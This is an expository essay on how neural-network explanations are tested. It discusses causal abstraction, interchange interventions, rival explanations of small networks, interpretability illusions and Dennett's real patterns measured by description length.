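Geiger, Harding and Icard also wrote down the weights of a small neural network that does the task. Each of its neurons uses the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The first layer has two neurons for each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

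h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let a be h₁ + h₂, which equals |x₁ − x₂|, and let b be h₃ + h₄, which equals |x₃ − x₄|. Each is 0 if the objects in its pair are the same and 1 if they are different. The next layer calculates ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The last neuron adds these up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". There are only four cases:

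| Left pair | Right pair | a | b | Sum before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (yes) |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 (yes) |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 (no) |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 (no) |

The network uses 0.99 because a weight of −1 would make the sum 0 in the last two cases, and the network would always answer "yes".

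### Swapping activations between two runs

The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 possible inputs, but this doesn't show that the network works like the algorithm. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the right answer is "yes" whenever an even number of them are 1, so a network could get every answer right by counting the 1s, without comparing the pairs.

An interchange intervention can test how the network gets its answer. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂, with equal activations meaning "same". On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the left pair is the same and the right pair is different, so the network outputs 0.01, or "no". On (0, 0, 0, 0), h₃ and h₄ are both 0. If we copy these two activations into the run on (0, 0, 1, 0), b becomes 0 and the output is 0, or "yes", even though x₃ and x₄ are still different.

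The algorithm gives the same result. On (0, 0, 1, 0), B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the answer is "no". On (0, 0, 0, 0), B₂ is 1. If we copy this value into the first calculation, B₁ and B₂ are equal and the answer becomes "yes".

A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network if the two match in this way for every intervention in a chosen set. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

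Here L is the network, H is the simpler model and i is an intervention on L. The matching intervention on H is ω(i), and τ translates the values of L into values of H. On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. This must be identical to the result on the right side, where we make the matching intervention on the simpler model and run that instead.

Our network passes every interchange test. There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to copy the right pair's activations from one run into another, and 256 for the left pair, but each leads to one of the four cases in the table. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) built a larger network that compares triangles, squares and pentagons, and used a program to check more than half a million interventions on it.

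Whether the algorithm matches the network depends on which interventions we test. If the left pair is the same and we set h₃ and h₄ both to 1, they are equal, which should mean "same", so the algorithm would output "yes". But b is then 2, so the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "no". No input ever makes h₃ and h₄ both 1, so this mismatch doesn't count against the algorithm as an account of how the network handles its inputs. However, the algorithm would poorly predict what happens when someone damages the network. Interchange interventions avoid the problem by copying only values that some input produces.

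The network has 13 variables and the algorithm has seven. Geiger and colleagues show that any simplification of this kind consists of three operations. Here we ignore the network's second layer, merge h₃ and h₄ into one variable, and treat the combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as a single value, "different". They compare this last operation to Yablo's pigeon, for whom scarlet and crimson both count as red. Merging the values is also an example of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, because once we know that the right pair is different, whether h₃ or h₄ is active makes no difference to the output. "The answer was 'no' because h₃ was 1" is true, but it leaves out that the answer would have been the same if h₄ had been 1 instead.

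People chose this network's weights by hand so that each pair would have its own neurons. Training rarely produces such a clean separation. Geiger and colleagues report that in networks that learned the task from examples, no groups of neurons corresponded to B₁ and B₂. The algorithm fitted these networks only after researchers described the activations using weighted sums of many neurons instead of single neurons. This is reasonable in moderation, but it raises the question of which redescriptions to allow.

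### Scoring an explanation that is partly right

Most simple models fit a real network only approximately, so researchers need a way to score the fit. In the general method Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers choose how to measure the difference between the network's translated result and the simple model's result, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the differences into one number. The simplest score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

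A rival algorithm for the pairs task shows why this score is useful. It compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, and answers "yes" if both comparisons have the same result. This gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. To test whether our network works this way, we can take h₁ and h₂ to record whether x₁ = x₃, and h₃ and h₄ to record whether x₂ = x₄. If we run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) and copy in h₃ and h₄ from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0), the output is still "yes", because x₃ and x₄ are the same in both runs. The rival algorithm predicts "no", because x₂ and x₄ are different in the second run. It is right for 128 of all 256 such swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than chance, compared with 100 per cent for the original algorithm.

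Methods that look only at inputs and outputs can't distinguish these two algorithms. One such method is LIME, which fits a surrogate model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's measure of accuracy is a special case of their score, in which researchers intervene only on the inputs. The rival algorithm would get a perfect score on LIME's measure.

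The percentage of matching answers is less useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a simple model of addition that handles only multiples of ten. To add 17 and 25, it rounds them down to 10 and 20 and gets 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. It is wrong by ten whenever the last digits add to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. The largest error is 10, and someone who worries about rare but dangerous failures should look at the largest error as well as the average.

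Researchers have used these ideas to study how language models do arithmetic, recall facts and judge the sentiment of a text. The experiment by Im and colleagues on suggestions in prompts also fits the scheme, though they did not present it this way. The simple model would be a chain in which the user's suggestion changes the activations at the question and at filler tokens, and these activations change the reply. If the suggestion worked only through this chain, copying those activations from one run into the other would remove all of the suggestion's effect. In both language models it removed less than a fifth, so the chain describes one route by which the suggestion works but is a poor model of its whole effect.

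### Parts and how they fit together

Philosophers called the new mechanists want an explanation to identify a system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour, rather than only list what depends on what. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this to neural networks, whose parts may be neurons, layers or groups of neurons that work together. Researchers first break the behaviour into smaller tasks (decomposition), then look for the part that performs each task (localisation). Sometimes they also build a model of the parts to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition).

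Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that we need explanations of this kind to use AI safely. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label that says "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Removing the label shows that the answer depended on it, but not why a written word has this effect. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and makes similar mistakes with other labels easy to predict.

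Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers found a group of neurons that detects curves, with about 50,000 weights across five early layers. The earliest neurons respond to simple edges and stripes. Later ones combine these into short lines and then into longer lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. To check that the neurons weren't just recognising particular curved objects, the researchers showed the network artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or filling. They also built a curve detector of the same design, setting all the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

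Kästner and Crook think building this copy was a severe enough test to give us confidence in the explanation. The copy shows that a circuit with this design can detect curves. But the two algorithms for comparing pairs also give the same answers, and only one of them describes what our network does. Intervening inside the original network would give better evidence. For example, we could copy the activations of its line detectors from one image to another and check whether the curve detectors respond as the explanation predicts.

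This suggests that mechanistic explanation is less of an alternative to interventionism than it may seem. Describing what a part does largely means describing what would happen if its inputs or activation were different. For example, according to the CLIP explanation, certain neurons depend on both pictures and words, and the answer depends on those neurons. Kästner and Crook themselves recommend causal abstraction for testing claims about parts.

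Mechanists also require that we locate the parts. This is easy in the hand-made network, because h₃ and h₄ are the part that compares the right pair. In a trained network, the same neurons may contribute to both comparisons. Kästner and Crook allow a part to be spread over many neurons in this way, which lets their account apply to trained networks but makes it less clear what counts as a part.

Dividing a network into parts also doesn't show which details an explanation can leave out. Woodward points out that small things can greatly affect large ones, as when a virus helps to defeat an army. But chemists can ignore nearly everything about an atom's nucleus except its mass and charge. Similarly, a single neuron might reverse a chatbot's label, while the exact activations of a thousand others might not matter once we know what they jointly represent.

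Finding the parts also takes much more work than changing a word in a prompt, as Kästner and Crook admit. That work is probably not worthwhile for someone who wants to know why a chatbot called one review positive. It is more likely to be worthwhile for an airport that uses an image model to scan luggage for weapons, because the luggage will contain objects that nobody has tested the model on.

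## When several explanations pass the same tests

The hand-made network for comparing pairs passed every swap test for one algorithm, while the rival algorithm passed only half of them. Trained networks seldom give such a clear result. Researchers often find several algorithms, or several groups of neurons, that pass the same tests but imply different accounts of how the network works. This is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by interventions alone:

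1. An account of how a network works is a good explanation if it correctly predicts the results of the interventions we try.
2. Two incompatible accounts can both predict those results correctly.
3. Incompatible accounts can't both be right about how the network works.
4. So a good explanation, in this sense, may be wrong about how the network works.

The argument affects the claim that a network runs one algorithm and not another, which is stronger than Woodward's minimal explanations. Several of those can be true of the same output, so the argument doesn't affect them.

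### A rock that runs every program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised an older version of this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. Putnam divided seven minutes of such an object's history into one-minute stages. If "A" means any condition the rock is in during minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and "B" means any condition it is in during minutes 2, 4 and 6, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton, so if running the right program is all it takes to have a mind, rocks have minds.

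Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had described only what the rock did, not what it would have done under other conditions. A real implementation must go from state A to state B whenever it is in A, even in different surroundings. It must also have the right transitions for states it never enters.

Chalmers then found that an object with a reliable clock, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, still satisfies this requirement for every automaton without inputs. If the object also keeps a record of its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, a machine that always outputs 0, if given such a dial and record, counts as running a program that checks whether each input number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

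To exclude such cases, Chalmers used automata whose states have several parts. He required each part to correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions to affect one another as the automaton's parts do, whatever combination of values they have. A contrived object could still meet these requirements, but one with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thought that even these objects should not count, and left it to others to find the condition that excludes them.

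One object can implement several automata, as when a computer runs two programs at once. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories meant to block Putnam's conclusion that every object implements every automaton are still consistent with the weaker result that some objects implement several. Neural networks raise the same difficulty because one network may seem to run several programs, though nobody thinks it runs every program.

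### Translating a network into any algorithm

Researchers usually can't require each step of an algorithm to have its own region of a trained network, because training spreads information over many shared neurons. They therefore translate a layer's activations into new variables and look for the algorithm's steps among those. The translation must be one-to-one so that they can change a new variable and translate the result back into activations.

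Geiger and colleagues show how much a translation can do, using a small circuit for the pairs task. The circuit has two inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the objects in the left pair are the same, and 0 otherwise. D₂ is 1 if the final answer is "yes", which the circuit works out from all four objects in a single step. The output is a copy of D₂, and D₁ has no effect on it. Nothing in this circuit seems to represent whether the right pair is the same. But we can define new variables:

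B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ is now 1 exactly when the right pair is the same. Suppose the left pair is the same and the right pair is different, so D₁ is 1, D₂ is 0 and the output is "no". To change B₂ to 1 without changing B₁, we have to set D₂ to 1, which changes the output to "yes". The algorithm that compares each pair separately also predicts "yes". It correctly predicts the result of every other swap too, although the circuit never uses the result of comparing the left pair.

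In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under broad conditions, every algorithm that solves a task passes all interchange interventions under some translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can, and that the network solves the task. In each layer, any two inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must be reachable from some activations. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order. Roughly, the result holds because a translation can recover the whole input from a layer's activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the translation can supply activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

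The hand-made network from the pairs task violates the assumption that no layer loses information, because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations. The rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃, which are equal for the input (0, 0, 0, 0) but not for (1, 1, 0, 0). Since the network's activations are identical for these two inputs, no translation can make the rival algorithm fit. Language models probably keep much more information. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained models of this type almost certainly satisfy the assumption, if we ignore rounding.

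Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find such translations in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly. Using a small neural network as the translation, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover this result because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

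The translation probably computed much of the solution itself. Sutter and colleagues trained it on the outputs that the algorithm predicts, so it could learn to do this. When they allowed only linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, the score for their largest model was nearly perfect only after full training, and the score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. They see this as a reason to favour linear translations, but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally.

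### Can a linear translation mislead?

Researchers had already argued about linear translations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a toy network that takes in a number x and computes three activations:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The obvious explanation is that h₃ carries x to the output. If we copy h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the output changes from 1 to 5.

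But we can get the same result without touching h₃. In the run on 1, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ are both 1. Suppose we copy only the sum from the run on 5 and keep the difference at 1. Then h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The sum appears to carry the number, even though h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues called such cases an interpretability illusion, because the intervention activates a normally dormant pathway.

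They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Copying one weighted sum of activations in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average, although copying the whole layer didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the weighted sum that can't affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. They did not reject the method altogether. Elsewhere in the model, copying a weighted sum reversed the answer 74.8 per cent of the time, and 63.1 per cent after the same removal.

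Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the removal check to h₃, the activation that supposedly carries the number in the toy network. After the removal, copying from the run on 5 gave an output of only 1.8, so the check would also reject the explanation that Makelov and colleagues considered obviously right. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the suspicious intervention in GPT-2 reversed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such an effect still matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer.

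Wu and colleagues are right about the check. In the toy network, the two explanations are also closer to a tie than they first seem, because we can write the output as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description the sum does carry the number to the output, while the other two terms cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but find it implausible that language models contain such cancelling parts in nearly every layer where the method would find them. That seems a good reason to prefer h₃, but it is based on a view about what networks are likely to contain, not on the interventions.

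The method remained in use after the dispute, and Sutter and colleagues used a version of it in 2025. Geiger and Icard, who had both signed the reply, later joined Harding in arguing that any translation that supports control may be enough to explain one fixed behaviour. They said that predicting what a system will do in new situations requires stricter limits on translations.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

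Rival explanations also appear without any translation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could search through their possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either check succeeds.

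The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for parts of the network, called circuits, that still gave the right outputs with everything else removed, then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. In the algorithm-first search, they chose two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

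As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

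These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and only locate it in different neurons. A network may contain two working copies of an algorithm, and then each explanation is right about one copy. The circuit-first test also shows only that a circuit could do the task alone, not that the full network relies on it. Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores on the same network, so the scores can't be used to choose between them.

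### Dead salmon in random networks

Some methods can produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing 1,000 places with no real effect produces about 50 false discoveries.

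*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the reviews were positive, and a probe could partly predict this. Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is much better than chance but no better than a random network's. This can happen because even with random weights, the activations preserve some information about the words, and a word like "superb" is evidence that a review is positive.

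The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network they want to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure mistakes. They can then give each explanation e a score:

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart the two answers are, so lower scores are better. If all the questions are about swaps and each mistake counts as 1, L(e) is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the evidence determines a single solution. If several explanations tie for the lowest score, the problem is not identifiable, and researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method found.

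Explanations can tie for different reasons. If researchers allow very flexible explanations, many will fit the same data, and allowing fewer kinds helps. If the network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the output, trying more interventions helps. According to the paper, leaving questions out can't break a tie between explanations that answer every question correctly.

### Would stricter tests settle it?

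One could allow only linear translations. This would rule out the misleading translation of the pairs circuit, because B₂ is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ, and no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ does that. But researchers would then be assuming something about how networks store information that the same tests can't check. Linear probes read Othello-GPT's board poorly until researchers relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", so someone who insisted on linearity could have concluded too early that the network had no accurate board. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a non-linear way, though they know of no such case for a variable in a large pretrained language model.

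Linear translations are therefore a reasonable default, but they don't rule out all rival explanations. The disputed intervention on GPT-2 was linear, and Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations in plain groups of neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

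Testing explanations on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. New inputs can also separate algorithms that agree on the old ones. The two algorithms for comparing pairs give the same answers when there are only two kinds of object. But suppose the left pair is a triangle and a square, and the right pair is a triangle and a pentagon. Each pair contains two different objects, so the original algorithm returns "yes". The rival compares the first objects, which match, and the second objects, which don't, so it returns "no".

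This test requires new inputs on which the explanations disagree. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the rival explanations of the XOR network already get all four right, so there are no such inputs to try. Researchers must also decide which new inputs matter, and that partly changes what they are explaining. Someone who asks how a model handles these particular sentences may not care what it would do with other names.

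Comparing a trained network with random ones takes little compute. Researchers can give 20 copies of a network, for example, different random weights and apply the same method to each. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the result is significant at about the 5 per cent level, because the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 21. They can also randomise only one layer, or use a version from partway through training, to find out what that layer or stage contributes.

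A very flexible method can fail a comparison with random networks even when its explanation is true. If a translation gets a perfect score on random networks, a trained network can't score higher, whatever algorithm it runs. The comparison can expose bad methods, but it doesn't help to choose between two explanations that both score much higher on the trained network than on random ones.

### Accepting more than one explanation

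We could instead accept several explanations because they serve different purposes. Potochnik and other philosophers hold that the right description of something depends on what we want to know, so a user and an engineer may need different descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers are free to choose a purpose, but holds that once they have chosen one, there is an objective answer to which explanations serve it best.

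Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose the same throughout, so different purposes don't account for the rival explanations of the XOR network. They suggest that having several equally good explanations may sometimes be harmless. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network are equally good for predicting and controlling it, we may not need to choose between them.

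Someone who changes the network may need to choose between these explanations, however. Suppose a language model has two pathways that can each make it reveal a password, but researchers have found only one. Their explanation may pass all the tests they tried, but if an engineer disables that pathway, the model may still reveal the password through the other. Researchers who switch off part of a language model do sometimes find that other parts compensate. The engineer would be safer with a list of every explanation that passed, but for a network with only six hidden neurons, that list has more than 45,000 entries.

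## Real patterns as regularities that shorten a description

The rival explanations of the XOR network differ on what each neuron does, but under all of them the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Pattern-based accounts start from regularities like this one, which can hold however a system's parts produce them. But people also see regularities that aren't there, as astrologers do. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed identifying the real ones by comparing the lengths of descriptions.

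### Black bars and noise

Dennett printed six small pictures, frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. His program also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random: 1 per cent in frame D, 10 per cent in B, 25 per cent in A and C, 33 per cent in E and 50 per cent in F. The squares are obvious in D and impossible to see in F.

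We could send someone a frame by listing the colour of every dot. This takes one bit (a 0 or a 1) per dot, or 900 bits, and it works for any picture. We can send frame D in fewer bits by describing the squares and then listing the dots that don't fit them. There are about nine of these, and identifying one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so the list needs about 90 bits. Describing the squares takes a few more.

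Dennett borrowed the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which data are random if no description of them is much shorter than the full list. Dennett held that if there is a shorter description, the data contain a real pattern, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, if someone rewrote frame B as a string of letters and digits, we would probably not notice the pattern, but it would still be there.

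Noisier frames need a better way of recording the exceptions. Frame B has about 90 wrong dots, and at ten bits each the list would take 900 bits and save nothing. A more efficient code makes use of the fact that most dots are right. If a share p of the dots is wrong, the lowest possible average cost per dot, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For 900 dots this comes to about 73 bits for frame D, 422 for B, 730 for A and C, 823 for E and 900 for F. The description of the squares adds slightly to each total, so the total for F exceeds 900 bits. By Dennett's test, the squares are a real pattern in every frame except F, although the same program printed all six.

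There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so a system with a name for each of them would need names about 900 bits long. We therefore can't describe every frame in a few bits by giving it a name, such as "F".

Strictly speaking, frame F may contain a different real pattern. Dennett's program took its random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed, as chatbots' generators do, and he points out that such a generator is a short program. Anyone with the generator, the seed and the rule for the squares could reproduce F exactly, probably from fewer than 900 bits, though nobody would discover this pattern by looking at the frame.

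### Gliders

Dennett's other main example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, changes over time. It has a grid of square cells that are either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three of them are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off.

Some groups of cells behave like moving objects. The best known is the glider, a group of five cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, specifying one cell takes 14 bits, so listing a glider's five cells takes 70. A glider can travel in four directions and has four stages, so specifying its form takes 4 bits. Describing the same five cells as a glider therefore takes 18 bits, 14 for its position and 4 for its form.

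Gliders also make prediction easier. A glider moves ten cells along its diagonal in 40 steps, so we can predict its position without the 400,000 calculations needed to apply the basic rule to every cell. This prediction is less reliable than the full calculation because stray cells can break a glider, and a group of cells called an eater can destroy one in four steps. Generalisations about gliders therefore have exceptions, unlike the basic rule.

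A computer built from about 10¹³ cells, arranged in gliders and other such groups, could play chess. Someone who realised what it was doing could often predict its next output by working out a good chess move, which would take far less work than following trillions of cells. Dennett thought we do something similar when we predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires.

The example also exposes a gap in Dennett's test. The shortest exact description of a long Game of Life history is usually the starting grid plus the basic rule, and this description doesn't mention gliders. Gliders make the history much easier to predict but may not shorten an exact description of it. Dennett doesn't clearly separate short descriptions from easy predictions, but predicting from a short description can take a very long time.

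### Choosing between error and length

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones uses the simple pattern of black and white squares and expects to be wrong 33 per cent of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is much more complicated, but he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

According to Dennett, Brown's and Jones's patterns are both real. Brown's predicts more accurately, but Jones can get just as rich by betting on his own. Suppose each bet wins or loses £1. Jones then gains 34p per bet on average and Brown gains 90p. If Jones can place three bets in the time it takes Brown to work out one, Jones makes £1.02 for every 90p that Brown makes. Dennett says the choice between the patterns depends on how serious mistakes would be and how much calculation is practical. Engineers make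 the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. Astrology's supposed patterns fail the betting test, since nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

Dennett went further and argued that two patterns in the same data can conflict without either being wrong. He described two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but think it is running different programs. Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett said the question of which program it is really running has no answer. We could say the same about the rival algorithms for XOR, at least until someone changes the network.

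### Counting the bits in a model and its errors

No program can work out the length of the shortest description for every possible string, so Chaitin's definition is hard to apply. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a related quantity that we can calculate once we have chosen some models and a code:

description length = L(M) + L(D | M)

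L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M. L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D to someone who already has the model. In simple cases, these bits correct the model's errors. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the lowest total, L(M) + L(D | M).

Gładziejewski's example is the string 0110111001101110. He ignores the length of the instruction "repeat" and adds one bit for each error. Repeating 01 eight times gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 2 + 10 = 12 bits. Repeating 01101111 twice gets two digits wrong, for a total of 8 + 2 = 10 bits. Listing the whole string takes 16 bits. Repeating 01101111 is the shortest of these three descriptions, but there are shorter ones. Repeating 01101110 twice gives the exact string in 8 bits, and repeating 0110 four times gets two digits wrong, for a total of 4 + 2 = 6 bits.

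It may seem odd that a model with two errors beats one that is exactly right. The reason is that one bit is too little to charge for an error. To correct a digit, we have to say which of the 16 digits it is, which takes four bits. The last column of the table uses this higher price:

| Model | Bits for the model | Errors | Total at 1 bit per error | Total at 4 bits per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
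| Repeat 01 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 42 |
| Repeat 01101111 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Repeat 0110 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| List the string | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If each error takes four bits to encode, the exact model gives the shortest description, and repeating 01 no longer counts as a pattern. This is a better result, since repeating 01 gets more than half of the digits wrong. The result also depends on how many bits it takes to encode "repeat". If it took more than ten, listing the string would give the shortest description with either number of bits per error. These choices matter less with more data, because the description includes the model only once.

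The same calculation for 900 dots gives about 823 bits of corrections for Jones and about 258 for Brown. Brown's pattern therefore gives the shorter description as long as his extra rules take fewer than 565 bits, even if Jones makes more money.

The chatbot's labels are another example. Suppose it has labelled 1,000 reviews, half of them "positive", and we want to send the labels to someone who already has the reviews. A list of labels takes 1,000 bits. If the label matches the strongest adjective in 95 per cent of the reviews, correcting the exceptions takes about 286 bits. If stating the rule, including how to rank adjectives, takes 300 bits, the total is 586 bits. This is shorter than the list, so the rule describes a real pattern. With only 100 reviews, the list would be shorter, because it would take 100 bits and the rule alone would take 300.

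### Too many patterns

Dennett's test admits patterns that hardly seem worth counting. If the chatbot's label usually matches the strongest adjective in a review, it also does so on Tuesdays, and with enough reviews a rule limited to Tuesdays will shorten a description of that day's labels. A rule can also shorten a description of one batch of labels by luck and fail on the next batch.

James Ladyman and Don Ross addressed both problems in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Ladyman recounts in *Patterns All The Way Up* that they made real patterns central to an account of what exists according to science as a whole. They required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases outside the original data, which excludes lucky fits. They also wanted real patterns to be indispensable, meaning that anyone who ignored one would have an incomplete description of the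 world. This should exclude the Tuesday rule, which adds nothing for someone who already has the general rule.

The philosophers Suñé and Martínez agreed with the aim but argued in 2021 that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't achieve it, because it still counts some patterns that we could ignore without losing information. They proposed a simpler definition based on how long a description must be when the reader already has other information. Redundancy is difficult to define in a way that handles every case. In the 16-bit string, for example, repeating 0110 and repeating 1110 both give two errors. Either model is unnecessary if we have the other, but dropping both for that reason would lose the regularity they share.

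Other philosophers worry more about how real patterns are than about how many there are. Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism or treated patterns only as useful tools. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) defends a more firmly realist view based on how much interpretation it takes to find a pattern in a physical system. On this view, a system exhibits a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern.

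This fixes a weakness that Putnam's rock illustrates. We can match the rock's physical conditions to the states of any automaton, but only with a table that gets longer with every step. Similarly, someone could claim to find the black squares in frame F by changing the colour of 450 particular dots, but the list of changes would be about as long as the frame. On Millhouse's view, neither pattern is well exhibited.

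The Santa Fe Institute illustrates his idea with the dead salmon in the brain scanner. The researchers used a standard analysis that a fairly short program could carry out, but they also picked out a few places from a great many. Specifying one place out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so an interpretation that relies on many such choices is longer than it looks.

Millhouse's criterion also gives a reason to distrust the neural networks that Sutter and colleagues used to translate activations into an algorithm's steps, because stating such a network's weights takes many bits. The criterion is less useful against simple but misleading translations. In the circuit for comparing two pairs, one line was enough to define a variable for the right pair, even though the circuit never used that variable. A short translation is evidence that a pattern is in the system's states, but the system may not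 compute its output in the way the pattern suggests.

### Grammar in brains and networks

Linguists describe sentences using categories such as "subject", but nobody builds these categories into a language model. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that grammatical structures are nevertheless real patterns in Dennett's sense, both in people and in language models.

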